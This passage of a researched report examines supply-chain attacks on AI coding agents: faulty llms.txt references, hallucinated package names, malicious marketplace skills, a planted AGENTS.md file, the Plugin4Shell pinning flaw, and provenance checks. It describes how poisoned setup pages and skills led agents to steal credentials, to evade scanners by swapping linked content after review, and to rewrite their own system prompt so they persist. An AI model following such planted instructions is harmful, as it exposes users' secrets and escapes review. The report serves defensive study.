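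Common Crawl also ran a keyword search for prompt injections, which put ten files in the most serious category. Staff read all ten and found that six were false alarms. Technically skilled people had written the other four as jokes, tests or demonstrations.

A keyword search of more than half a million files found four deliberate injections, while Hertz found 120 sites with faulty references. The samples differ, and a keyword search will miss some injections, but an agent reading a technology company's llms.txt file still seems much more likely to encounter an honest mistake than a planted instruction. A scanner that looks only for suspicious wording would miss most of these mistakes.

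### Most of the files have few readers

Server logs suggest that AI systems ignore most llms.txt files. In the largest study, summarised by Common Crawl, the marketing software company Ahrefs looked at 137,210 domains. About 28% published the file, and 97% of those files received no requests. Semrush watched one site's logs for two months and saw no visits from four AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies.

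Smaller reports also find little evidence that AI systems read llms.txt on their own. Pizzol, in *llms.txt has a delivery problem*, cites a site owner who counted 52 requests for the file in a month, all from tools that audit sites for search engines. Redocly, which sells documentation software, reports in *LLMS.txt is overhyped* that none of the models it tested read the file unless the user pasted it in. The site specification.website notes that no AI vendor says its crawlers use llms.txt, although large AI labs publish one for their own documentation.

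These findings don't contradict Hertz's study. Ahrefs' remaining 3% is more than 1,100 files, and an average across all kinds of websites is weak evidence about a popular programming tool. Crawlers behave differently from an agent that needs to install something. In test runs by the vendor Ora, agents opened the homepage first, then the documentation, and reached llms.txt at about the third step, if another page linked to it. An agent on a programmer's computer may also fetch the file with an ordinary download tool, so a search of the logs for known AI crawlers would miss that request.

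If agents rarely open llms.txt, it is harder to tell where Hertz's agents found the names, and some of the calls may have come from the same mistake elsewhere. Documentation for people contains the same mistake. Aikido searched the READMEs and package files in npm, the main JavaScript registry, for commands that download and run a package by name. Many of the names were unregistered, and Aikido has claimed 128 of them. Deleting llms.txt files would therefore remove only one source of bad references.

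### Software that never existed

Some missing packages never existed. A language model can make up a plausible package name. Registering such a name is called slopsquatting, by analogy with typosquatting.

The best-known early evidence comes from the security researcher Bar Lanyado. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison describes how Lanyado asked several models 2,500 programming questions and noted which invented packages they recommended more than once. Repetition matters because an attacker gains little by registering a name that no model will suggest again. In January 2024, Lanyado published a harmless package under one of the repeated names, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months.

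This is far more than the 60–100 downloads that Aikido considers normal for an unclaimed name. But one automated system can download the same package many times, so we can't tell from the downloads how many people were fooled.

Klappholz, in *Hackers take advantage of AI hallucinations to sneak malicious software packages*, gives Lanyado's rates for four models:

| Model | Rate of invented packages |
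| --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 24.2% |
| Cohere | 29.1% |
| Gemini | 64.5% |

The models had instructions to say when they didn't know an answer, so a simple request for honesty didn't solve the problem.

These rates are out of date. They come from old models answering questions, whereas a current agent can read the project's code and look up a package name before installing it. TrendAI describes how coding agents use such tools to catch invented names that a model alone would miss. Bagmar and Saraf also included a control for this, and all seven models inferred the right name. That is encouraging, but it doesn't give a rate for obscure packages, about which a model has less information.

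An agent that never invents a package name may still install the wrong package because it trusts a document that an earlier model helped to write. If a company published an invented name in its documentation in 2024, an agent can still read it there today, even though models have improved. Looking the name up exposes it as invented only if nobody has registered it.

### People copy unsafe advice too

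Programmers followed bad advice from the internet long before they had agents. In *You Get Where You're Looking For*, Acar, Backes, Fahl and colleagues (2016) gave 54 Android developers programming tasks that involved security. Each developer could use only Stack Overflow (a question-and-answer site), only the official documentation, only books, or any source they chose. The Stack Overflow group wrote less secure code than the groups with official documentation or books, but their code was more likely to work than the official documentation group's.

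A year later, Fischer, Böttinger, Xiao and colleagues (2017) looked for the same habit in finished products. In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, they compared security-related code from the site with 1.3 million Android apps. They found such code in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those contained at least one insecure piece. A single insecure piece was enough to count an app, so the 97.9% doesn't mean that almost all advice on the site was bad.

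The main lesson for agents is that working code can hide a security problem. A developer under time pressure stops looking for problems once the program runs. An agent that judges its work by whether the installation succeeded can make the same mistake.

The advice about sources applies less well to agents. A rule such as "trust the vendor, not a forum" would have helped the developers in Acar's study, for whom official documentation was the safer choice. But it would have led an agent to the faulty name in Hertz's study, because the mistake was in the official documentation.

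Unlike copied code, which stays the same after a developer pastes it, a package name can lead to harmless software one day and malware the next. The malware may run as soon as the agent installs it, whereas an attacker still has to find and exploit the flaw in copied code.

Neither Hertz's study nor Bagmar and Saraf's had a comparison group of people, so neither can show that agents are more gullible than people. Hertz told an interviewer that agents treat vendors' documentation as "ground truth" and that the people supervising them don't question it either.

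### A genuine file can still be wrong

Even if an agent confirms that a company published a setup document and that nobody has altered it since, the agent could still install unsafe code. All 120 faulty sites could pass both checks. Whether the installation is safe depends on who now controls the package or domain named in the document.

Monitoring a file for changes isn't enough. webhosting.today found that none of the 110 hosting companies with an llms.txt file had a control that would detect an edit, and noted that the format has no way to sign a file. Monitoring and signing would both help against tampering, but neither would reveal that a stranger had registered an abandoned name.

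A document can also become wrong about its own publisher. Chabot, in *The llms.txt Standard*, describes files that a company generates once and never reviews, so they end up listing dead pages and outdated product names. Common Crawl found 32 llms.txt files that indicated the site didn't allow its crawler. It then checked robots.txt, the file that crawlers obey, on the 31 sites it could reach, and none of them blocked the crawler.

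Those errors were harmless, and the publishers knew their own rules better than anyone. They know less about a package registry, where other people can claim names without telling them. Checking a document's date might catch an old one, but a recent date doesn't show that the text is current, since a website builder can produce a new file from old text.

TechRadar suggests that companies clean up their documentation and that agents stop treating documentation as instructions to carry out. The second change would rule out much of what people want from an agent when they give it a setup guide. Cleaning up documentation is more practical, because a company can check whether each package and domain it mentions exists and who owns it. But it would have to repeat the check, because a name that is safe when the document is published can lapse later.

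## What has been found in shared skills and instruction files?

A shared skill, like the abandoned package names in Hertz's study, can be harmless when someone reviews it and later lead an agent to harmful code. In 2026, security firms found attackers doing this on purpose in public skill marketplaces. They also found thousands of skills that were already malicious when first scanned. One firm found a harmful instruction file on a customer's computer that nobody there remembered saving.

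### How a skill reaches an agent

A skill often starts as a folder in a public GitHub repository. A marketplace lists it, and users install it from there. The cloud company Vercel launched one marketplace, skills.sh, in January 2026 as both a public list of skills and a tool for installing them. In a talk on Truth in IT, the security firm Snyk compares skills.sh to a package registry. Other marketplaces are larger. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (Qu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites one with more than 631,000 skills and no mandatory security review.

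| Step | What happens | What can change afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published | The author puts the skill's files online | The author, or anyone who takes over the account, can edit them |
| Listed | The marketplace shows the skill with its install count | The listing and its count can stay while the files behind them change |
| Scanned | Software reads the files as they are that day | The verdict doesn't cover later versions or linked web pages |
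| Installed | A tool copies the files to the user's computer | The copy stays there even if the marketplace removes the skill |
| Loaded | The harness adds the skill's text to the prompt, and the agent may open further documents | A linked page may differ from the one a reviewer saw |

Most of the review happens at the scanning step, and scanners can reach different verdicts. On 16 February 2026, two of them checked the same skill on skills.sh. Socket's *virustotal-automation* (2026) records a pass, and Gen Agent Trust Hub's *virustotal-automation* (2026) records a fail with a high risk level. The fail was given because the skill fetches recommended plans from a remote server, so anyone who compromised that server could direct the agent. Both verdicts are defensible, since Socket apparently found nothing malicious in the files, but the skill depended on text that no scanner could read in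 advance.

Socket's record also identifies the exact version it checked, so the pass doesn't cover later edits.

### AIR's test skill

In June 2026, an experiment by the security firm AIR showed how much can go wrong after a skill is scanned and before an agent uses it (The Hacker News, 2026). AIR wrote a skill that offered to build a landing page (a web page that advertises a product) with Google's design tool Stitch. It submitted the skill to a GitHub collection of 156 skills, and the maintainers accepted it after a few days. The skill then appeared to share the collection's roughly 36,000 stars. AIR also advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

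The skill contained no malicious code. It sent the agent to a documentation site for setup instructions, and AIR controlled that site. At first the link led to Google's real documentation, and every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script sent only the user's email address to AIR.

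A careful reader would also have had trouble spotting the problem. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) found that an honest guide to a new tool would contain much the same instructions as the skill. Only the web address was wrong, and a reader would have to know where Google hosts Stitch to notice.

AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts, and could have taken full control of every one. Nobody outside the firm has confirmed any of this. If the number is right, it is better evidence of use than a download count, because AIR counted agents by the addresses the script sent back, and the script had to run to send them. But without AIR's data, outsiders can't check whether it counted repeat users more than once.

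Other parts of the story have better support. Hoppe traced the submission, its review and the skill file on GitHub, and found the file still available there in September. The Hacker News confirms that the scanners judge only the files submitted to them. It also notes that the security company Trail of Bits had bypassed ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners connected to skills.sh three weeks before AIR's report. Anthropic's documentation already warned that skills that fetch outside pages are risky because the content can change after review.

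AIR had a reason to make the result sound dramatic, since it was launching its own managed marketplace for skills. According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air*, written by one of the firm's investors, AIR later published another study and released its own scanner on the same day. This commercial interest makes the figure of 26,000 hard to rely on, but it matters little for the method, which anyone can check against how the scanners work.

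Pinning the skill to the reviewed version wouldn't have protected its users, because the skill's own files never changed.

### A cloned family with 1.7 million installs

Criminals used a similar delay in July. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attacker who copied the entire source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub organisation with a nearly identical name. Exact, harmless copies of Paperclip's skills appeared on skills.sh by 5 July. On 11 July, the attacker added an altered setup document to the skills, which told agents to run code that collected passwords and keys and sent them to the attacker's server. The listings kept the installs they had already gained.

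The main skill files still described ordinary tasks. The harmful step was in the setup document, which an agent would open only when it needed to install or start Paperclip, so someone who read just the main file would have missed it.

The same attacker also published two malicious packages on Python's main public registry. Outside researchers reported one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The altered skills stayed up for about three weeks and appeared on the marketplace's list of trending skills. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity, so the delay was in noticing the problem. Evidently, fewer people were watching skills than Python packages.

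By 2 August, the install counts for the family's skills totaled more than 1.7 million. Zenity Labs warn that this isn't the number of people affected, and that they don't know how many victims there were. A user who installed six of the skills would add six to the total, and automated systems can install a skill repeatedly. Several of the skills had counts near 300,000, so the number of separate installations could be closer to that figure if most users took the whole set. One skill already showed 2,264 installs on 5 July, three days after the attacker's first public activity, which seems a lot for an unknown publisher.

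Installing the skills did not necessarily lead to theft. Some users installed them before 11 July, and some who installed them later may never have asked their agent to set up Paperclip. Zenity Labs advises treating a computer as compromised if the malicious code ran on it, and otherwise investigating the install as an exposure.

Zenity also found skills that changed the agent itself, according to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*. One contained instructions for the agent to rewrite its own system prompt so that it would reinstall the skill if someone deleted it. Another replaced Claude's built-in tool for creating skills with a copy, without telling the user. Both are small examples of the lasting changes to an agent's configuration that MITRE's catalogue describes. The Next Web notes that Zenity sells agent security and used the findings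 to promote a free tool for testing skills.

### What the other counts measure

VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files for malware, has published the largest count of malicious skills. In February, its *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported hundreds of malicious skills for OpenClaw. VirusTotal had analysed just over 3,000 skills by then, according to its *Code Insight + OpenClaw skill packages, Private Scanning + Livehunt Rules* (2026). By October it had analysed 35,878 skills for various agents and classed 6,637 of them (18.5%) as malicious, according to its *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026).

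About 62% of the malicious skills contained no malicious code. The harm was in plain-language instructions, which ordinary virus scanners are not designed to flag. Most of these instructions were in full view. Only 90 skills (1.4%) hid them from people viewing the page while leaving them readable to the agent, though VirusTotal calls this a lower bound. Reading a skill before installing it would therefore reveal the instructions in most of these cases but, judging by the README experiment of Kao and colleagues, many readers would not recognise them as harmful.

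The 18.5% describes the skills that VirusTotal received, not the chance that a skill from a marketplace is malicious. People may be more likely to submit a file that worries them, but ClawHub sends its skills to VirusTotal automatically, so many of the submissions were probably routine. The total also includes a few demonstrations with harmless payloads and some near-copies, such as 14 skills that registered the agent with the same outside service.

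VirusTotal's total also leaves out files that nobody submits. A campaign that AIR disclosed on 27 November used malicious copies of popular Claude Code skills to steal passwords from Windows computers. IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026) reports that the copies kept the originals' features, so users had little reason to suspect them. Once running, the malware set Microsoft Defender, Windows' built-in antivirus program, to ignore certain items. The day before the disclosure, one of the skills was still on skills.sh, where it had passed three separate scans, and nobody had submitted its malicious files to VirusTotal.

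Other firms have counted different things. Bitdefender made an early estimate that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed were malicious, according to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team. *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a November report by the security company Acronis.

| Count | Reported by | Unit | What it doesn't show |
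| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6,637 of 35,878 | VirusTotal | Skills submitted for analysis | The share of malicious skills in a marketplace |
| About 17% | Unit 42, citing Bitdefender | OpenClaw skills from the platform's first weeks | The share today |
| Over 575 | Pogorelec, citing Acronis | Malicious OpenClaw skills | How many people installed them |
| 487 | IT之家, citing AIR | Affected code repositories, of which 413 were surviving copies of malicious skills | How many computers the malware infected |
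| 1.7 million | Zenity Labs | Installs, added up across a family of skills | Unique users or victims |
| About 26,000 | The Hacker News, citing AIR | Agents that AIR says it reached | Anything an outsider has verified |

None of these is a count of victims, and a large number of malicious skills doesn't necessarily mean a large number of thefts, because much of the malware that exists can fail to reach anyone. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*, reports that Unit 42 examined 405 malware samples linked to AI and found that only 12 had reached computers in real use. Those samples weren't skills, which may well spread more easily because marketplaces promote them.

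### An instruction file in a Downloads folder

Harnesses load instruction files automatically, so one can reach an agent without the user installing anything. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* (October 2026) describes an example. The firm's software blocked a customer's coding agent from installing a known malicious package. Investigators traced the instruction to install it to an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, disguised as engineering notes. The file was written to make the agent rewrite its own configuration, which could have led it to run malware or give away the user's login token. Forever Security says it stopped the attack before any code ran.

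Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever Security suspects a website, because a web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without asking the user. Operating systems make it hard to run a downloaded program by accident, but they treat a text file as harmless. The firm later built such a page and reproduced the attack with Codex and Claude Code, using the original file in an isolated virtual machine for the Codex test. This shows that a website could have delivered the customer's file, but the user might instead have downloaded it as part of something else.

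This is a single incident, and the only account comes from a company that sells protection against such attacks. It is still unusually relevant because an attacker outside a laboratory apparently tried to use an instruction file to change an agent's configuration. The file's effect on Codex is better established than its origin, since the company ran the original file.

The post's estimate of how many people are exposed is less clear. It says that about half of customers run a coding agent inside their Downloads folder, but also that half of the companies measured had employees who used these agents at all. Both could be true only if nearly every company with employees using agents had someone running one in Downloads. Even then, the figure would be a share of companies, not of users.

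Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since an agent that follows the AGENTS.md file in its folder is working as designed. But the design itself seems flawed. A harness could ask the user before loading an instruction file from a folder that websites can write to. This would rarely interrupt users, because few people keep projects there on purpose.

### Harmful examples in skill documentation

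Qu and colleagues tested how agents behave once a malicious skill is in the prompt. They had Claude Opus 4.6 expand 81 hand-written skills into a set of 1,070. Each skill's documentation contained harmful code or settings as part of an ordinary-looking example. Agents often copy examples from documentation into their own work and run the result, so the documentation doesn't need to contain an explicit instruction to do harm. The researchers gave each agent a routine request related to the skill.

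The study tested eight pairings of harness and model and recorded whether the agent refused, wrote the harmful code without running it, or ran it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the tested models, judged the results. Two experts checked a tenth of its judgements and mostly agreed.

| Harness and model | Harmful code written or run | Harmful code run | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 13.5% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
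| Claude Code, GLM-4.7 | 16.8% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude Code, MiniMax-M2.5 | 20.5% | 13.3% | 1.5% |
| OpenHands, Sonnet 4.6 | 22.0% | 10.7% | 12.6% |
| OpenHands, GLM-4.7 | 33.5% | 27.1% | 10.1% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 27.0% | 25.5% | 64.5% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 11.6% | 3.8% | 61.0% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 4.2% | 6.5% |

The paper's summary misleadingly compares a success rate of 11.6–33.5% for these skills with 0% for explicit instructions to do the same kind of thing. The 0% counts only attacks that ran, while the higher rates also include code that the agent wrote but never ran, which can still do damage if the user runs it later. The researchers also measured the 0% only for Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. With that model and tool, the harmful examples ran in 2.3% of cases (25 of 1,070), so the difference is real but much smaller than the summary suggests.

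Both ends of the range are also unreliable because the researchers divided by all 1,070 attempts, including those that ended in a technical error. Codex had the lowest rate, 11.6%, partly because 61% of its runs failed. Among the runs that finished, Codex wrote or ran harmful code in about 30%, and MiniMax in OpenHands did so in 76%. These aren't reliable estimates either, since the runs that finished may not be typical of the rest, but they show that Codex's 11.6% isn't evidence of a particularly safe agent.

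The harness made a large difference. GLM-4.7 ran the harmful code about eleven times as often in OpenHands, which had no protections of its own in this test, as in Claude Code. With Sonnet 4.6, the number of skills whose code ran rose from 25 in Claude Code to 115 in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues still conclude that the harness hardly matters for a well-trained model like Sonnet, because only five of the skills that it refused in Claude Code ran in OpenHands. But most of the increase apparently came from skills whose code Sonnet had written in Claude Code without running it, and whether the code runs is important to a user.

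The experiment starts after someone has installed the skill and the harness has loaded it, so the rates don't measure the risk of browsing a marketplace. All five models date from April 2026 or earlier.

### Responses from marketplaces and agent makers

OpenClaw responded to the early malicious skills by working with VirusTotal. Every skill submitted to ClawHub is now scanned automatically, and the marketplace blocks any found to be malicious, according to Black & White Path's *OpenClaw Teams with Google VirusTotal to Tackle AI Agent and Skill Security*. ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy* calls this screening a baseline level of security and warns that many other sites also share skills.

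Stricter scanning can block useful skills along with malicious ones. Qu and colleagues found that one scanner caught 90.7% of their malicious skills, but they report no test of it on benign ones. In *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, Churchill (2026) ran NVIDIA's scanner on the skills a small company used every day. The scanner recommended against installing 15 of the 53, and nearly all of those were official plugins from the tools' vendors. A marketplace would lose many useful skills if it blocked everything such a scanner flagged, but it would gain little from the scanner if it ignored the warnings.

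Taking down a malicious skill is quick, but variants or installed copies often remain. In February, ClawHub removed a skill the day after Snyk's researchers found it, but Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports that a close variant was soon active with nearly 100 installs. Vercel and GitHub couldn't remove the cloned Paperclip skills from people's computers. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that users have to delete those copies themselves.

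Agent makers have changed less. Qu and colleagues reported problems to the developers of all four harnesses, and each confirmed one. OpenHands added a standing warning that repository content is untrusted, and its agent then refused all three attacks that had previously worked. Gemini CLI had let a project's files approve tools in advance when it ran unattended, and its developers restricted those permissions. In Codex, agents had created settings files that changed where packages come from. This broke no sandbox rule because such files are a normal part of a project. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Code treats a skill's content as instructions without a separate permission prompt, and the paper describes no fix.

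## Which provenance checks help, and what does each one prove?

Claude Code treats a skill's text as instructions, so users have good reason to find out who wrote a skill and whether anyone has changed it. Provenance checks can often tell them, but people easily mistake a pass for a sign that the skill is safe. It helps to keep three questions apart, for setup documents and packages as well as skills:

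- authenticity: did the stated publisher really publish this?
- integrity: are these exactly the files that the publisher released or a reviewer approved?
- soundness: is it safe and suitable for the computer that will use it?

All the checks in the table exist in some form for packages. Fewer exist for skills, and fewer still for instruction files such as AGENTS.md.

| Check | What a pass proves | What it leaves open | Skills and instruction files |
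| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name and publisher | The name and account are the expected ones | Who controls the account now | Marketplaces list a publisher for each skill; a loose file has none |
| Allowed sources | The files came from an approved address | What that address serves today | Proposed for skills |
| Pinning by fingerprint | The files match a chosen version | Whether that version was good | Available for skills; covers an instruction file if it is part of a pinned project |
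| Digital signature | The holder of a particular key signed these files | Whether the holder is honest and still controls the key | NVIDIA signs its own skills; no common scheme for instruction files |
| Build attestation | A stated system built the software from a stated source | Whether the source is harmless | Mostly proposals |
| Freshness and revocation | The version is recent and nobody has withdrawn it | Problems that nobody has reported | Marketplaces remove listings, but not installed copies |
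| Content review | A person or scanner found nothing to object to | What they missed, and later changes | Common for skills |

### Names and publishers

A name check looks for package names that someone could mistake for better-known ones. Bagmar and Saraf included one in their pre-install check, which examines an installation command before it runs. The program compares each name with a list of popular packages and flags small differences in spelling or punctuation. It also flags names missing from Python's main registry and packages first released less than 30 days ago. The age rule would have flagged newly registered packages like those in Hertz's study.

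Checking a package's name can show that the name is established and doesn't closely resemble a more popular one, but not that the project needs the package or that the original author still controls it.

A publisher check covers the account behind the name, but accounts and repositories can change hands. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* refers to the firm's earlier report on 925 skills hijacked through takeovers of their repositories. AIR says the hijackings affected 134,000 agents. A user who knew only a skill's familiar name and good reputation might have had no sign of the takeover.

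Filenames are little help in checking where an instruction file came from, because every AGENTS.md file has the same name. The user has to look at the project the file belongs to, and a file found alone in a Downloads folder doesn't belong to any project.

### Allowed sources

A source check compares a download's address with a list of approved addresses. Bagmar and Saraf propose a graded version. An agent would install from Python's main registry but warn about known flaws, and install silently from a private registry that the organisation had configured. It would stop and ask about an unknown registry, and refuse an unencrypted connection. They write that no current agent or package manager has this built in.

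Checking that a package comes from an approved registry would have helped in the tests, where most agents missed untrusted registries. But passing this check proves only where the files came from. Anyone can publish on a public registry, so if that registry is approved, a malicious package on it would still pass.

A short list of trusted addresses also blocks legitimate work. The list in Bagmar and Saraf's program contains only the addresses of Python's official registries, so the program would flag the widely used PyTorch registry. A company that uses PyTorch would have to add that registry to its list.

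A draft published by the IETF (2026), the body that develops internet standards, ties each skill to a "trust root", such as an organisation's GitHub page. An agent must reject a skill whose address doesn't begin with that root. The rule is useful if the user or their organisation decides which roots to trust. Otherwise, a stranger could declare a root and host a harmful skill under it. The rule also wouldn't have stopped AIR's test skill, whose harmful instructions came from a linked page.

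### Pinning by fingerprint

A fingerprint is a short string that software calculates from the contents of a file or folder. Changing even one character in the files changes the fingerprint. To pin a version, someone records the fingerprint of the files they reviewed. The installer later calculates the fingerprint of the files it receives and stops if it doesn't match the recorded one.

In April, GitHub (2026) added skill pinning to its command-line program. The program records the fingerprint of each skill's source folder and compares it with the online version when the user asks for updates. Publishers can also make a release immutable, so even the project's administrators can't alter it.

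Evil Martians' *Ship agent skills like packages* describes an open format from Cloudflare in which a website publishes an index of its skills, with a fingerprint for each. According to specification.website's *Agent Skills discovery*, the fingerprint lets an agent detect changes and check a download's integrity. But if the index and the skill are on the same site, an attacker who takes over that site can replace both. A user who had saved the earlier fingerprint would notice the change, but a new user would not.

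Red Hat (2026) warns that some coding-agent plug-ins have neither a pinned version nor a fingerprint, so anyone who reinstalls one gets whatever its repository contains at that moment.

Pinning can also keep a project on a flawed old version, as it did in Bagmar and Saraf's tests. And a fingerprint doesn't cover the web pages a skill links to, as AIR's test skill showed.

### Plugin4Shell and the missing comparison

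In September 2026, AIR disclosed a flaw, which it named Plugin4Shell, in how four harnesses handled pinned plugins. Plugins are packages that can add skills and other tools to an agent. The harnesses requested the pinned version but never checked that the files they received matched it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore supply different files, and the harness would still report that it had installed the pinned version.

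A careful user or marketplace could have done everything right and still been exposed. The reviewer could have approved a harmless version and the marketplace could have listed its correct fingerprint, but the user's computer did not compare the download with that fingerprint, so the pin gave no protection. The user might not have had to install anything new. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, notes that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default.

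The repair is small. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes it as one line of code that checks what arrived and stops if it doesn't match the pin. AIR argues that only the makers of the harnesses can restore the full guarantee, because the harness interprets the pin. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' public pages on 27 September:

| Harness | Status |
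| --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0; AIR verified the fix on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it for most users |

Anthropic's release notes for 2.1.179 didn't mention the fix, so a company that read them to decide how urgently to update would have had no reason to hurry. Digital Matters also points out that GitHub's reference for Copilot says later changes in a repository don't affect pinned installations, which is the guarantee that AIR found missing.

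AIR had a commercial reason to publicise the flaw, because it sells a plugin marketplace and says its customers were not affected. AIR says in its headline that millions of agents were affected, but this refers to exposure, not known attacks. The flaw is better established than AIR's count of agents for its test skill, because OpenAI's public changelog lists a fix that verifies pinned plugins.

### Digital signatures

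A digital signature links a fingerprint to a publisher. The publisher signs the fingerprint with a private key, and the user's software checks the signature with a matching public certificate. The user can then accept a new version from the same publisher without anyone recording its fingerprint by hand.

NVIDIA has a working scheme for signing the skills it publishes. Its *Verify Signed Agent Skills* explains that each signature covers the skill's whole folder, including scripts and supporting documents. This matters because an attacker can leave the main file unchanged, as happened with the cloned Paperclip skills. Strict verification also fails if someone adds a file after signing.

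NVIDIA scans and reviews a skill before signing it, but says, "Signing does not prove a skill is safe." In its announcement, NVIDIA describes the signing as a public experiment.

The announcement also shows how a guide written in good faith can weaken a check. Its sample commands include an option to ignore files added after signing, although the documentation recommends strict verification for production releases. A user or agent who copies the sample gets the weaker check. NVIDIA also instructs users to download the certificate from the same GitHub repository as the skills. Someone who took over that repository could replace the skills, signatures and certificate together, and a new user would have nothing to compare them with.

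Stolen keys and dishonest insiders remain a problem for any signing scheme. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) suggests combining signatures with a signed list of what each skill may do. A dishonest insider would then have to sign a list that included the harmful permission, leaving clear evidence. But the list limits a skill only if the harness enforces it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* found that Claude Code applies a skill's list of allowed tools, while Anthropic's toolkit for building other agents doesn't read it.

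A common packaging format might make signing easier to adopt. In August 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and three other companies published Agent Plugins 1.0, a shared format for distributing skills and tool settings, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026). Publishers could then sign one package for several harnesses, though each harness would still have to verify the signature. Shan's study suggests that agents won't verify signatures unprompted.

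### Build attestations

Most programs go through a build step that turns source code into the package users install. A harmless source repository doesn't prove that the package is harmless, because someone could have added code during the build. A build attestation is a signed statement of which system built a package and from which source.

Sigstore and SLSA provide much of the basis for provenance checks. Sigstore lets developers sign software with a short-lived certificate tied to an account or an automated build, so they don't have to guard a key for years. SLSA is a framework for recording how software was built.

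Red Hat's *Who really built that?* describes how to verify such a record for a file that identifies an agent. The software checks the signature against its certificate and confirms that the signer is the expected repository and build process. It then looks for the signing event in a public log and reads the details of the source. The log makes secret signing harder because publishers can search it for signatures they didn't make.

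Ordinary developer tools already use these records. For example, the GitHub command-line program has had build attestations since version 2.50.0 and immutable releases since 2.93.0. Bagmar and Saraf write that no coding agent consults Sigstore before installing a Python package, so much of this evidence goes unused.

An attestation can be true and still accompany malware. Bagmar and Saraf describe an attack on Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition project, in which attackers got the project's own automated build system to release versions that mined cryptocurrency. An attestation for those versions could have named the right repository and build system.

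This kind of record is still mostly planned for skills. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) lists a Sigstore-like protocol, with a public log and build records, as future work. It would be most useful for skills that include compiled programs. A skill made only of text has no build step, so a signature on the text already provides most of the same assurance.

### Freshness and revocation

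A signature stays valid even after someone finds a problem in the signed files, so users also need to know whether the version is current and whether anyone has withdrawn it.

Bagmar and Saraf's program looks up each pinned package version in OSV, a public database of known flaws. It warns only if a later version fixes the flaw, and it names the earliest version that does, so the user can always act on the warning. But a version with a known flaw can pass if nobody has fixed the flaw yet.

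New versions carry a different risk. In 2026, attackers released malicious versions of LiteLLM, an established Python package, and users downloaded them more than 119,000 times in under three hours. Checking a database won't catch a release nobody has reported. The program's 30-day rule wouldn't have helped either, since it counts from a package's first release, not its latest. Waiting a few days before accepting any update would avoid many short-lived attacks but also delay security fixes, including the one for Plugin4Shell.

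Withdrawing a skill is harder because marketplaces can't delete installed copies. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) proposes recording, for each agent run, which skills were installed, which ones the agent used, and their versions. If a skill later proved harmful, a company could find the affected runs without investigating every computer. The paper acknowledges that keeping these records adds overhead.

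Instruction files rarely have anything similar. A publisher can correct an online guide, but nobody notifies the people whose agents already copied the old advice into a local file.

### Content review

Content review is the only check here that directly examines whether the material is safe. A person or a scanner reads the files and looks for harmful code, suspicious instructions or requests for more access than the task requires. The result is a judgement, and the skill that fetched remote plans isn't the only case in which verdicts were split.

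On 20 April 2026, two scanners examined a skill that helps agents sign software with Sigstore. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *implementing-sigstore-for-software-signing* (2026) rated the skill safe because its connections and downloads were normal for that work. Snyk's *implementing-sigstore-for-software-signing* (2026) rated it medium risk, partly because the agent reads Sigstore's public log, where anyone can submit entries.

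Snyk's concern applies to provenance records in general. If an agent reads a record to decide whether to trust a package, the record adds outside text to its prompt. Ordinary software can verify a signature without interpreting any text as instructions, so it is better suited to this check than the agent.

A review also goes out of date when the files or linked pages change. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, therefore recommends monitoring skills as they run and trusting them less if they make unexpected tool calls or try to access resources they don't need.

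### Can a prompt make agents check?

Asking the agent to do these checks might be the simplest way to get them done. Bagmar and Saraf tried this with three Codex models and two problems from their main study, a hidden untrusted registry and a package version with a known flaw. They added increasingly specific security instructions to the setup request and ran each model five times per instruction. The table combines the results for the three models.

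| Security instruction | Hidden registry caught | Flawed version caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 of 15 (0%) | 0 of 15 |
| Be careful about security | 5 of 15 (33%) | 0 of 15 |
| Verify names and sources | 13 of 15 (87%) | 0 of 15 |
| Verify sources, with the relevant settings named | 14 of 15 (93%) | 0 of 15 |

The instructions about sources clearly worked, but the rise from 0% to 93% probably overstates their effect. In the main study, the same three models caught the hidden registry in 9 of 30 runs (30%) without any security instruction, so the 33% for the general reminder may be no improvement. The last instruction also told the agents to look for the kind of setting that the researchers had hidden.

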